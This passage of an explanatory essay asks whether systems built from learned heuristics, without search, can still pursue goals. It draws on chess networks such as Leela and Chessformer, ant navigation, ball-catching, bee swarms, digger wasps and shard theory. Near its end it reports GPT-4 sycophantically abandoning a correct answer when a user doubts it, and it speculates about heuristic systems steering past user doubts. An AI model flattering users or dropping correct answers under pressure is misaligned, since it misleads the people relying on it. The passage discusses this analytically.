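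| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | One move deep | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network | One move deep | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full engine | Tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | Tree search | 2711 | 99.8% |

Ruoss and colleagues fixed the scale of their tournament ratings by setting the transformer's rating equal to its rating against bots, so the match between the two is not a separate finding. They also warn that the engines differ in training and in the information they receive. For example, Leela and AlphaZero receive the game's earlier moves, while the transformer receives only the current position.

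Comparisons within one engine still give some idea of how much search adds. Tree search adds 440 points to Leela's value network, which corresponds to an expected score of 93% against the network alone, and 478 points to AlphaZero's. Comparing moves one step deep adds less, 126 points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero, although those figures also reflect differences between the policy and value networks. A network can therefore store much of the skill that search produced, but search during play adds a lot more.

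Ruoss and colleagues described 2895 as grandmaster level, the highest title in chess. They offered three possible reasons for the drop of about 600 points against bots. People tend to resign when clearly losing, while bots play on and give the network a chance to make a mistake. Few people on Lichess play against bots, so ratings in the two pools may be on different scales. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely.

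Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" to "grandmaster". Online ratings run well above tournament ratings for players of equal strength, and the evidence against people is almost all from online blitz. The only other record they found was a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where a claim to the title would have to be settled. Slow games would probably favor the people, since the network does the same amount of computation however long it has. Some researchers still say that such networks can reach grandmaster strength, including Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) in *Chessformer*. "Master" seems the safer description, and it is still a remarkable level for a system that looks one move ahead.

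### Failing to finish a won game

The network beats strong players but sometimes fails to win when it has an overwhelming advantage. The cause is its training labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it outputs the number of moves to mate instead of a score in centipawns. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all these cases as a 100% chance of winning, regardless of the number of moves.

In one game against a person rated 2145, the 9-million-weight version could force mate in three moves with one knight check or in five with another. Both moves fell into the highest of the 128 intervals, and the network played the slower one. A mate in five also wins, but on the next turn the network receives only the new position, with no record of its earlier moves, and again several moves score close to 100%. It may continue the mate it started or switch to a different one. Because the scores don't favour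 faster wins, it can keep moving between won positions without finishing the game.

Wandering is risky because every extra move is another chance to make a mistake. If each move carried a 1% risk of a serious mistake, the risk would be about 5% over five moves and 39% over fifty. The game can also end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, and the network cannot detect this because its input does not include earlier positions.

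Ruoss and colleagues added two fixes outside the network. If a move would cause a third repetition, the program resets its score to 50%. If the five best moves all score above 99%, the program plays whichever of them Stockfish ranks highest. The player on Lichess therefore had help from a search-based engine in finishing games it had nearly won.

A system without deep search can still persist towards a goal. Suppose the labels had been higher for quicker mates than for slower ones, and the network had learned them accurately. From a mate in three, the highest-scoring move would lead to a mate in two, and the next would lead to a mate in one. The network would finish the game without any memory or plan by taking the highest-scoring move each time, because the scores would rise with each step towards mate.

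The network already persists in this way for most of the game. If an opponent blocks an attack, it evaluates the new position and finds another way to improve its chances. It stops making progress only where the labels no longer distinguish between positions. So its behaviour fits the aim of reaching a position that Stockfish rates as won better than the aim of checkmating the king. An observer who assumed that it was optimizing for checkmate would predict its play well for most of the game but badly near the end.

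Indecision is therefore weak protection against goal-directed behaviour in a question-answering system. How persistently the system's learned responses steered towards an outcome would depend on where its training scores levelled off, which an outsider might not know.

### Looking ahead within one forward pass

The final comparison looks only one move ahead, but the network might look further ahead within each forward pass. Ruoss and colleagues found some support for this when they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. The two-layer network solved 54.7% of puzzles, the sixteen-layer network solved 81.3%, and the thirty-two-layer network solved slightly fewer than that. Both step-by-step calculation and recognising complicated patterns would need several layers, so the result fits either explanation.

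In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) directly examined Leela's policy network, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved in a single pass and a weaker network failed. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's move after the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook checkmates on h4.

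Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) with those from a slightly altered position. On average, this cut the odds of the correct first move by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Changing the most influential of the ordinary squares had less than a third of that effect in log odds. A small classifier given the network's internal numbers also identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

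In another experiment, on what would happen after the third move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the parts of the network that follow a particular piece's movement from using information about the square where that piece would land. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, the odds of the correct first move fell by at least as much as in a drop from 50% to 18% probability. The network's choice therefore depends on representations of a future move and, it seems, on some of that move's consequences.

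These results concern unusually difficult positions, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead everywhere. They also studied only one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that a chess network held information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the signal was weak at that distance. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal ways to win. Disturbing the network's information about the third move of one line often made it more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compared the lines by their later moves.

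However, the components involved varied with the type of position. One mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, and another was more active when it did not. The effects also depended on whether successive moves landed on the same square. A general search procedure should not need different parts for these cases, but a collection of specialised patterns might. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

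*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a more sceptical view. Its standard for search is what chess players call calculation, which means carrying out moves in one's head and then evaluating the resulting position. The essay argues that the results of Jenner and colleagues do not establish that Leela's network has learned such an algorithm.

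The doubt is reasonable because a stored pattern can include future moves. An experienced player may recognise the knight sacrifice on g6 as a familiar trick that includes the rook's arrival on h4. A network that had learned this trick would need to check whether a rook could reach h4. Disturbing the information on that square would therefore ruin the network's answer, even if it had never worked through the sequence step by step. The experiment on the consequences of the third move is harder to explain this way, but a detailed enough pattern could cover those consequences too.

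In the discussion of that essay, one commenter replied that they had argued only for a particular structure inside Leela, and did not know what it would mean to call the network purely pattern recognition or purely reasoning. This seems right. The network may do a little search, looking a few moves ahead on a couple of candidates, but the evidence for a single general procedure is much weaker.

### When a safer move overrides the solution

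Even when Leela's policy network finds a solution by looking ahead, it does not always play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. The paper collects 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

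In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Some of the lost solutions led to checkmate in two. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still there, though somewhat weaker. Sandmann and colleagues infer that the network calculated normally and that a learned preference for safe play then overrode the result.

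To test this, they adjusted the network's internal numbers in one of its last layers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The adjusted network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

The increase supports their explanation but does not prove it in every case. The adjusted network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer, so some of the improvement came from bolder play in general. Bold play helps in puzzles because they are chosen for having a winning tactic, which most ordinary positions lack.

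The late layers also do much more good than harm in ordinary games. A player that used the output of the second-to-last layer had a rating of 1670, while the full network reached 2268. The final layer therefore adds about 600 points overall. Its adjustments favor caution, which helps in most positions but spoils some sacrifices.

Sandmann and colleagues also considered whether the network had learned these errors from its training targets. Developers train Leela's policy network to predict how often a tree search tries each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have strongly favoured the right answer. Search during play also corrected the error, but it needed more computation because the final layer had directed it away from the solution.

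This is a mixed system, in which a limited form of look-ahead competes with learned rules about safety. Finding search-like machinery inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do, because the rules can lead to a different move than look-ahead alone would. Knowing only the rules is not enough either, since they don't account for the solutions that look-ahead finds.

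### Newer networks and the cost of training on puzzles

In May 2026, Monroe and colleagues described Chessformer, a transformer whose design follows the geometry of the board more closely. They trained a version with 191 million weights on games that Leela had played against itself using search, so it too learned from earlier searches. In their tournament, the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues was again rated 2299. Chessformer reached 2374 when it chose a move in a single forward pass and 2466 when it compared the positions after each legal move.

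The single-pass result matters because the network chooses a move without scoring each candidate separately. It is probably a little stronger than the earlier network, which does score them separately, and it uses about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion. Both ratings have a margin of error of more than 35 points, so the exact difference in strength is uncertain.

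Monroe and colleagues also used Chessformer with search, in the full Leela engine. It added over 100 points there, so the better network improved play with search as well as without it. Versions of that engine won three online tournaments that included Stockfish.

In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues started from the released Chessformer and trained it further. They reasoned that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one, because a player without search is weaker and reaches different kinds of position. They had the network play against itself without search for about 2,000 training updates, rewarding it for results. In their best runs, puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to almost 95%. Playing strength rose by at most about 17 points, and they caution that some of this small gain comes from picking the best of many runs.

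When a copy of the network was trained further on puzzle solutions alone, its accuracy rose to 96.8% on puzzles it had never seen, and from 60.0% to 68.0% on the hardest ones, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, the copy won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

The fall in strength suggests that much of the skill consists of more specific habits, which training can improve in one kind of position while damaging them in another. If one internal search procedure produced both puzzle-solving and ordinary play, improving it on puzzles should have helped with both. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the fall to the mismatch between the puzzles and the positions that arise in the network's own games. Because every puzzle contains a winning tactic, the copy may have learned to play as if one existed in positions where none did. The result is also compatible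 with a small search procedure that relies on evaluations of ordinary positions, if the puzzle training made those evaluations worse.

The original Chessformer also solved fewer puzzles as the calculation got longer. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Part of the decline arises because the network has to find every move, so errors accumulate. But the first move also seems to be harder to find in longer mates. The network found the first move of a mate in two about 99 times in 100. If the positions after a correct first move in a mate in five resemble an ordinary set of mates in four, of which it solved 77.2%, then it found that first move about three times in four. An exhaustive search with enough time would find every mate.

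Self-play mostly helped the network choose moves that it had already considered likely. When the original network chose the wrong move, the correct one was its second choice in 71% of cases, and the fine-tuned networks got 29% of those right. They solved none of the 186 positions where the correct move had ranked sixth or lower. A network cannot learn from the reward for a move it never tries. These results fit Millidge's expectation that an amortized system stays close to what it learned in training, although this self-play was designed to stay near the original network.

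### A closed world with an answer key

Chess is unusually well suited to systems that learn rules because its answers are so easy to obtain. Stockfish can score any position in 50 milliseconds, imperfectly but far better than a person could. This is why Ruoss and colleagues could collect 15.3 billion examples. No one can answer a question such as how to cure a disease with 50 milliseconds of computing time.

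A comparison with a general language model gives some idea of how much Stockfish's labels help. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that learned mainly from text, had a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. The specialised transformer was rated 544 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 96% against it. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source.

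The rules of chess also never change, so a network can rely on the same regularities in every game. Cruz suggests testing these networks on versions of chess with slightly different rules. That would be a much better test of whether they calculate, just as the closed road distinguished the route search from the route store. We can't tell from high ratings under the standard rules how a heuristic answerer would handle a new kind of question.

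A chess network can also affect its opponent only through the game, because each of its outputs is one legal move from a list. It cannot learn that flattery or threats would help it win, since it has no way to express them. Chess therefore provides no evidence about whether a system that answers people in words would do world-directed optimization.

Within those limits, the results are better evidence that heuristics can produce skill than that they make a system less goal-directed. A network can store enough of the results of search to beat nearly every human player at fast chess, using a single forward pass per move. But training rewarded that network for winning positions, and it pursues them against opponents who are trying to stop it, so removing the search did not remove the goal it had served.

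## How insects, animals and people reach goals through interacting heuristics

A chess network can keep working towards a won position without deep search, but the rules of chess never change. Animals face wind, rivals and interfering experimenters, and some of them still reach a particular outcome using a few rules that biologists can study separately. These cases test the idea that a system made of separate rules has no goal, and they show which disturbances such rules cannot handle.

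### How a desert ant gets home

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* searches for dead insects on the salt pans of Tunisia. A forager may go more than 100 metres from its nest, whose entrance is an inconspicuous hole in flat, almost featureless ground. It finds its way back mainly by path integration, keeping a running total of the distance and direction of every stretch it walks. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), the ant gets its direction from the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind. It gets distance from its own steps and from the way the ground seems to move past its eyes.

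If stretch $i$ has length $d_i$ and heading $\theta_i$, measured anticlockwise from east, the vector that leads home is

$$H = -\sum_i d_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i).$$

Suppose an ant walks 20 m east, 30 m north and another 20 m east before it finds food. It is now 40 m east and 30 m north of the nest, so the vector from the ant to the nest is $H = (-40, -30)$. The nest is 50 m away to the south-west, although the ant walked 70 m. To get back, the ant only needs running totals of the two components of $H$, not a record of its route. If it has to go 10 m west around an obstacle on the way back, $H$ becomes $(-30, -30)$ and still points at the nest.

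The weakness appears when an experimenter picks up an ant at the food and sets it down right beside its nest entrance, as Voegeli and colleagues describe. The ant ignores the smell of the nest, the familiar small landmarks and the other ants running in and out, and hurries away in the direction that would have taken it home from the food. In the example, it would stop about 50 m from the nest on the far side. Its total goes back to zero only once it is inside the nest, whether it walked in or the experimenter forced it in.

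The ant's other main routine uses remembered views. The ant stores views of its surroundings along its routes, and Voegeli and colleagues think it later compares its current view with the stored ones and moves in the direction where they match best. This can work even in places the ant has never visited, because a panorama changes little over a short distance.

The two routines sometimes disagree, such as when an experimenter carries the ant sideways. Hoinville and Wehner (2018), in *Optimal multiguidance integration in insect navigation*, modelled how the ant resolves the conflict. In their model, each routine produces a vector that points in the direction it indicates, with a length proportional to the certainty of that direction, and the ant follows the sum of the two vectors. If path integration points west with a length of 3 and the views point south with a length of 1, the ant heads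 18° south of west. If the path-integration vector shrinks to a length of 1, the ant heads 45° south of west. The model reproduced the results of many experiments in which researchers gave ants or honeybees conflicting cues, including some designed to show that bees navigate by a mental map.

Real ants take intermediate courses of this kind. Wehner, Hoinville and colleagues (2016), in *Steering intermediate courses*, conclude that the routines all run in parallel and need no supervision beyond the weighted sum. Even the weights may come from a rule of thumb. In the neural model of Sun, Yue and Mangan (2020), in *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects*, path integration gets more weight when the home vector is longer. Length is a reasonable stand-in for certainty about direction, because a 1 m error in the ant's position turns a 50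 m vector by only about 1° but can turn a 1 m vector by 45°. Length is an imperfect measure, because errors also build up with walking time, and a long, winding trip may end close to home.

Because of those errors, path integration often brings the ant near the entrance but not to it. The ant then searches systematically, walking in widening loops that occasionally return to where the search began, as *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* describes. The wider loops cover more ground, and the returns make sense because the nest is still most likely to be near the starting point.

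For the last part of the journey, the ant follows carbon dioxide drifting from the nest entrance. Other colonies' nests give off the same gas, and their ants attack strangers, but homing ants still walk past these nests until they reach their own area. *How the insect central complex could coordinate multimodal navigation* explains this with the same kind of weighting, in which a long remaining home vector outweighs the smell. On its own, the smell could lead the ant to the wrong nest, and path integration alone could miss the right one.

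Ants can also use the stored vectors in new ways. Voegeli and colleagues trained 60 ants in channels whose walls hid the landscape. Each ant learned to find food at feeder A, 4.5 m from the nest, and at feeder B, 5.7 m away in a direction 45° to one side. The experimenters then removed the food from A and opened a new channel that ran from A past B. After searching near A, 40 of the 60 ants made their first U-turn on the side where B had been. If the ants had chosen sides at random, 40 or more would have turned on that side in about one of every 150 such experiments. Of 17 ants trained only on A, 8 turned first on one side and 9 on the other.

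The channel walls also cut off part of the sky, which distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. The ants searched hardest near where the distorted compass would put B, not at its true location, which is good evidence that they were using path integration. Voegeli and colleagues suggest that the ant keeps both food vectors available, and that A's weight falls as the search there fails, until B's vector takes over. The ant then walks until its running total matches that vector. This mechanism lets the ant switch destinations when one fails without simulating the two journeys and comparing how they turn out.

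### Catching a ball

People also use rules of this kind, even though they can plan. To catch a high ball, a fielder in cricket or baseball has to be in the right place within a few seconds. A method that needs only the angle $\alpha$ at which the fielder looks up at the ball is simpler than the obvious one, which is to work out where the ball will land and run there.

Ignore air resistance for the moment. The ball leaves the ground with upward speed $u$ and horizontal speed $v$, and gravity $g$ brings it down after $T = 2u/g$ seconds. For a fielder standing at the landing point, the ball's height and horizontal distance at time $t$ are

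$$y = ut - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}gt\,(T-t), \qquad x = v\,(T-t).$$

The tangent of the gaze angle is the height divided by the distance, and the factor $T-t$ cancels:

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{y}{x} = \frac{gt}{2v}.$$

The tangent grows at the constant rate $g/2v$. For a fielder anywhere else on the line of flight, its growth speeds up or slows down. If $u$ and $v$ are both 15 m/s and $g$ is rounded to 10 m/s², the ball lands 45 m away after 3 seconds, and three fielders see the following values of $\tan\alpha$.

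| Time | At the landing point | 5 m too far back | 5 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 2 s | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 s | 1.00 | 0 (ball lands in front) | Ball has gone overhead |

The table implies that the fielder should run forward if the tangent's growth is slowing down and back if it is speeding up. The fielder doesn't need to estimate $u$, $v$ or the landing point.

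This derivation assumes a ball in a vacuum, and air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%. However, a fielder who is free to change speed can keep the tangent growing steadily whatever path the ball takes. Suppose the fielder runs so that $\tan\alpha = ct$ for some positive constant $c$. Then the horizontal distance to the ball is always

$$x = \frac{y}{ct}.$$

When the ball's height $y$ reaches zero, $x$ must also be zero, so the fielder and the ball arrive together. Any positive $c$ works, as long as the fielder can run fast enough. This holds for any flight path, so wind and drag do not matter.

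McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, tested whether people do this. They filmed six skilled catchers while a bowling machine 45 m away fired about 50 balls at each, at speeds that made the balls land up to roughly 10 m in front of or behind them. The fielders kept the acceleration of the tangent close to zero. It differed reliably from zero in only one of 15 randomly sampled catches by one man, and in two of 27 catches by the others. Except on very short runs, the fielders were still moving when they made the catch, whereas someone who knew the landing point would presumably run there and wait.

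In a further experiment, the machine sent some balls higher, so that they took about 4 seconds instead of 3 to reach a similar spot. The fielder ran more slowly instead of getting there early, and again arrived at the same time as the ball. In one failed attempt, a fielder started too late and the tangent kept accelerating. He kept speeding up, as the rule requires, until the ball passed over his head.

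McLeod and Dienes caution that the fielders might know where the ball will land and choose not to use that knowledge, and that the films do not show how the brain tracks the tangent. They also tested only balls hit straight towards the fielder. Still, the fielders' behaviour is goal-directed in the sense that they reach the same outcome by varying the means, and the calculation behind it includes neither the landing point nor a comparison of alternative runs.

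### Groups that choose and carry

A group can also pursue a goal that none of its members represents. When a honeybee colony divides, a swarm leaves the old hive and hangs from a branch while scouts look for a cavity to nest in. A scout that finds a good one returns and dances to indicate the site's direction and distance. Scouts dance longer for better sites, and each scout dances less every time it returns, whatever the site's quality.

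The shrinking dances magnify differences between sites. Suppose a scout begins with 90 circuits of the dance for a good site or 30 for a poor one, and dances 15 fewer each time she returns. The good site gets 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits, and the poor one gets 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total circuits, even if no bee has seen both sites.

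Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher (2004), in *Quorum sensing during nest-site selection by honeybee swarms*, tested the idea that scouts tell when the swarm has chosen a site from the number of other scouts there. They gave each of four swarms one nest box in one trial and five identical boxes close together in another. The five boxes spread the scouts out without making the site any worse, yet the swarms took much longer to prepare for departure and to take off. Responding to the number of scouts usually serves a swarm well, but here it caused a delay that a planner comparing sites would have had no reason to make, because any of the five boxes would do.

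Ants that carry food together have a harder problem, because the load has to fit through gaps. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, online 2024, print 2025) describes an experiment in which ants and people were given the same puzzle at different scales. They had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans*, the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80, while the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers put handles on the people's load and stopped some groups from speaking or gesturing.

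Working in groups helped the ants but not the people, who did better alone. Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* reports that large groups of ants kept moving in one direction long enough to avoid repeating mistakes, which the researchers call collective memory. This memory belongs to the group because it comes from the way many ants pull on the load. Groups of people who could talk to each other performed about as well as their average member, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. But one person working alone solved the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants. Rules that combine well can therefore make a group much better than its members but still not as good as a single planner.

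The group's persistence can also be a handicap. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, explains in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that the shared motion carries a load past rocks but would leave it stuck in dead ends. Individual ants that know the way then pull the load free. The ants' simple group dynamics and better-informed individuals make up for each other's failures.

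The same ants remove obstacles before the load reaches them. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* describes a corridor 3 cm long that the experimenters filled with 70 to 75 beads, most of which the ants had to remove before a large piece of food could pass. Workers cleared the side nearest the nest, where the load would need to go. A scent mark left by another ant is enough to set off the clearing, so a worker does not need to foresee the blockage or even know about the load.

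### Telling a goal from a habit

Behavior that follows rules can look much like foresight, so psychologists have designed tests to tell the two apart. For them, "goal-directed" means more than tending to bring about an outcome. In *Goal-directed instrumental action* (1998), Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson require that the animal act because it knows what the action produces and currently values that result. An action is a habit if it fails this test and the situation triggers it directly because it was rewarded there in the past.

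Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal's behavior depends on how much it currently values the outcome. In *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*, Christopher Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while another kind arrived whether they pressed or not. They then made one kind repellent by following it with an injection that caused nausea. When they gave the rats the lever again, they withheld all food so that no pellet could teach the rats anything new about pressing. The rats pressed less if the repellent pellet was the kind they had earned by pressing. Pressing had never been punished, so a rule that only connected the lever with pressing would have kept its strength.

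Adams found in 1982 that rats with about 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food had lost its value, whereas rats with about 500 kept pressing. With more practice, pressing had changed from a means to food into a habit. The same animal, with the same lever and pellet, can therefore pass this devaluation test early in training and fail it later, so one failure does not show that the animal never had a goal.

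Another test removes the effect of pressing by delivering food just as often when rats don't press. Rats that press to get the food should then press less. Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that, after a single episode of illness, rats pressed less only if they had tasted the food again since then. So an animal may have to experience an outcome directly to learn its value.

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a two-step task for people. The player first chooses between two symbols. One leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other has these chances reversed. On the screen that appears, the player makes a second choice, which may pay money with a probability that drifts slowly during the game.

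Habit and planning predict different choices after an unusual outcome. Suppose the player picks the symbol that normally leads to pink, lands on blue by chance, and wins. A player acting from habit would pick the same symbol again, because money followed that choice. A planner would pick the other symbol, because it more often leads to blue. The 17 people in the experiment did some of each. A reward made them more likely to repeat their choice, but the size of the effect depended on whether they had reached the screen by the common or the rare route. A model that mixed planning and habit fitted their choices better than a model of either alone.

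This is weaker evidence of search than it may seem, because a player could learn the rule "if the last win was on blue, choose the second symbol" and behave exactly like the planner without comparing any outcomes. The devaluation test is harder to pass with a learned rule, because the rat has had no chance to learn one for the newly spoiled food. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by changing what an outcome is worth and checking whether the model's choices change accordingly.

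### The wasp that repeats itself

The best-known example of an animal stuck following a rule is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which feeds its young paralysed crickets. The wasp drags a cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. In the usual version of the story, the wasp did this 40 times and would have continued indefinitely. Dennett used the story for decades, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

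*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket away 40 times and gave up before the wasp did. But he also tried this on another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. He treated those wasps as exceptions, and later writers left them out. Cognitive scientists mostly took the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Wooldridge. A likely source for his account, published in 1931, reports contrary results from two American naturalists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, in the same paragraph as the anecdote.

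The Peckhams had tested one wasp of a related species on three days. It broke its routine after they had moved the prey four times on the first day, four on the second and seven on the third. Later researchers found that the number of repetitions varied widely between species. Gerard Baerends, working on a wasp that hunts caterpillars, counted up to 20 repetitions before the wasp pulled the caterpillar in. Walter Teschner found no more than three or four in another species.

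Jane Brockmann published the most careful version of this experiment in 1985. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to as many as 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the burrow visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Of 14 wasps that she tested again, four stayed in the loop and five broke out. The anecdote is therefore wrong as a general claim about these wasps, though some do behave as it describes.

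The visit is also more useful than the story suggests. Some wasps turn around inside the burrow so they can pull the prey in, and Brockmann thought that returning to reposition the prey helps stop it from jamming in the tunnel. On steep sand, prey slides away even when no experimenter moves it. Teschner watched one wasp lose its caterpillar six times on a slope. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped the caterpillar by the middle, placed it above the hole and held it with its legs while turning round.

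Baerends also found that the wasps could be much more flexible. His wasps looked after several nests at once and visited each to check on the larva and the remaining food. When he changed the contents of artificial nests, the number of caterpillars a wasp later brought depended on what it had found during the inspection, sometimes a day earlier. The same insect can therefore repeat one step 20 times and still adjust a day's work to the needs of its young. Keijzer concludes that the cricket test reveals little about insect behaviour in general. Failure on one artificial test would reveal equally little about the overall flexibility of any other system made of rules.

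### Shard theory

Evolution supplied most of the wasp's rules, whereas an AI system gets its rules from training. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, tries to describe how values could arise through training. In their account, a person's values are "shards", which past rewards have formed and which influence decisions when particular contexts activate them. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* gives friendship as an example. A friend's smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet or to tell a joke. After many such episodes, the person has a general inclination that affects decisions involving friends.

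Pope, who defended the theory in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, looks for what AI training has in common with learning during a human lifetime. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same ideas to any agent trained by reinforcement. For example, an office robot rewarded in training for emptying bins and for recharging before its battery ran out might have a bin shard, which full bins activate, and a charging shard, which a low battery activates. When both are active, the robot's behaviour depends on their relative strengths, much as the ant's heading depends on two vectors. To predict what the robot would do in a new building, one would ask which situations had strengthened each shard, rather than look for one quantity that the robot maximises.

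Shard theory partly supports the hopeful view of heuristic systems. In this theory, training need not give a system a single objective, which makes the extreme pursuit of one quantity less likely. However, shards are a kind of goal, so a system can have many aims even without a common objective.

Critics dispute how well the theory describes people. The main objection in *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) is that the theory resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences, which let a general belief or intention change what a person values in many contexts at once. A related difficulty is that the rats stopped pressing the lever for spoiled food without any new reward or punishment for pressing, so the strength of a past association cannot fully explain the change. A defender can reply that shards influence planning as well as reflexes, but the planning then needs its own explanation.

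Another objection comes from twin studies, which indicate that part of the variation in people's biases is inherited, leaving less for learning during a lifetime to explain. The theory also lacks a mathematical definition of a shard, so nobody can yet tell whether a given group of artificial neurons is one. This makes its claims about AI hard to refute, because the theory can describe any behaviour afterwards as a contest between shards.

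A deeper disagreement is whether a collection of shards would last. Some people say that if they could rewrite their own motives, they would keep a few large ambitions and discard their smaller desires. An AI that could modify itself might do the same and become more like a maximiser. Shard theory allows for this, since the strongest shards would determine the choice to rewrite. Without this ability, the robot's bin shard has no obvious way to remove the shard that competes with it.

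### Rules outside the conditions that shaped them

How well a rule copes with new conditions depends on whether its cue still predicts the outcome. The fielder's rule rests on geometry that holds for almost any ball coming towards the fielder, so it works for flights the fielder has never seen. An ant's use of smell to identify food is less reliable. *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* describes an experiment in which ants carried a silicone ring through randomly scattered cubes as if it were food, because it had been kept overnight in a bag of cat food. The ants' way of moving the load worked in each new arrangement of cubes, but their way of choosing what to carry failed because the ring smelled of food without being nutritious.

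Natural selection also sets how much an animal relies on each cue. *Ant Navigation* (Cheung, Hiby and Narendra, 2012) reports that when the surroundings differ from those in which an ant learned its route, some species still walk 90% of the home vector, while others stop relying on it after only 50 cm. The difference probably reflects habitat, since an unfamiliar view provides little information on a bare salt pan but may be a useful warning among landmarks. Neither level of reliance suits every habitat, and an ant moved to the other kind of habitat could not adjust unless it could learn.

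Learning corrects some failures. The Peckhams' wasp eventually pulled its prey straight in, and rats with little practice stopped working for food that had made them ill. Having several cues also helps, provided they do not all fail together. An ant set down beside its nest had the right smell and landmarks available, but still ran away from it because path integration outweighed them.

A question-answering system made of heuristics could therefore keep pursuing an outcome despite obstacles that were common in its training, such as a user's doubts. It would probably do much worse against new kinds of obstacles, unless it could learn during use or the cues it relies on happened to remain reliable.

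## How sycophancy steers users without explicit planning

Users often doubt the answers of question-answering systems, and many assistants respond by backing down. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) includes an example in which GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user doubts this and asks whether it is sure, GPT-4 apologises and changes its answer to India.

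The word "sycophancy" suggests a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that it traditionally describes a person who flatters insincerely for personal gain. For a language model, it refers to a pattern in the answers, which alone doesn't show that the model is pursuing a goal. Ordinary training can produce this pattern without any plan to change the user.

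### From ratings to agreement

Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

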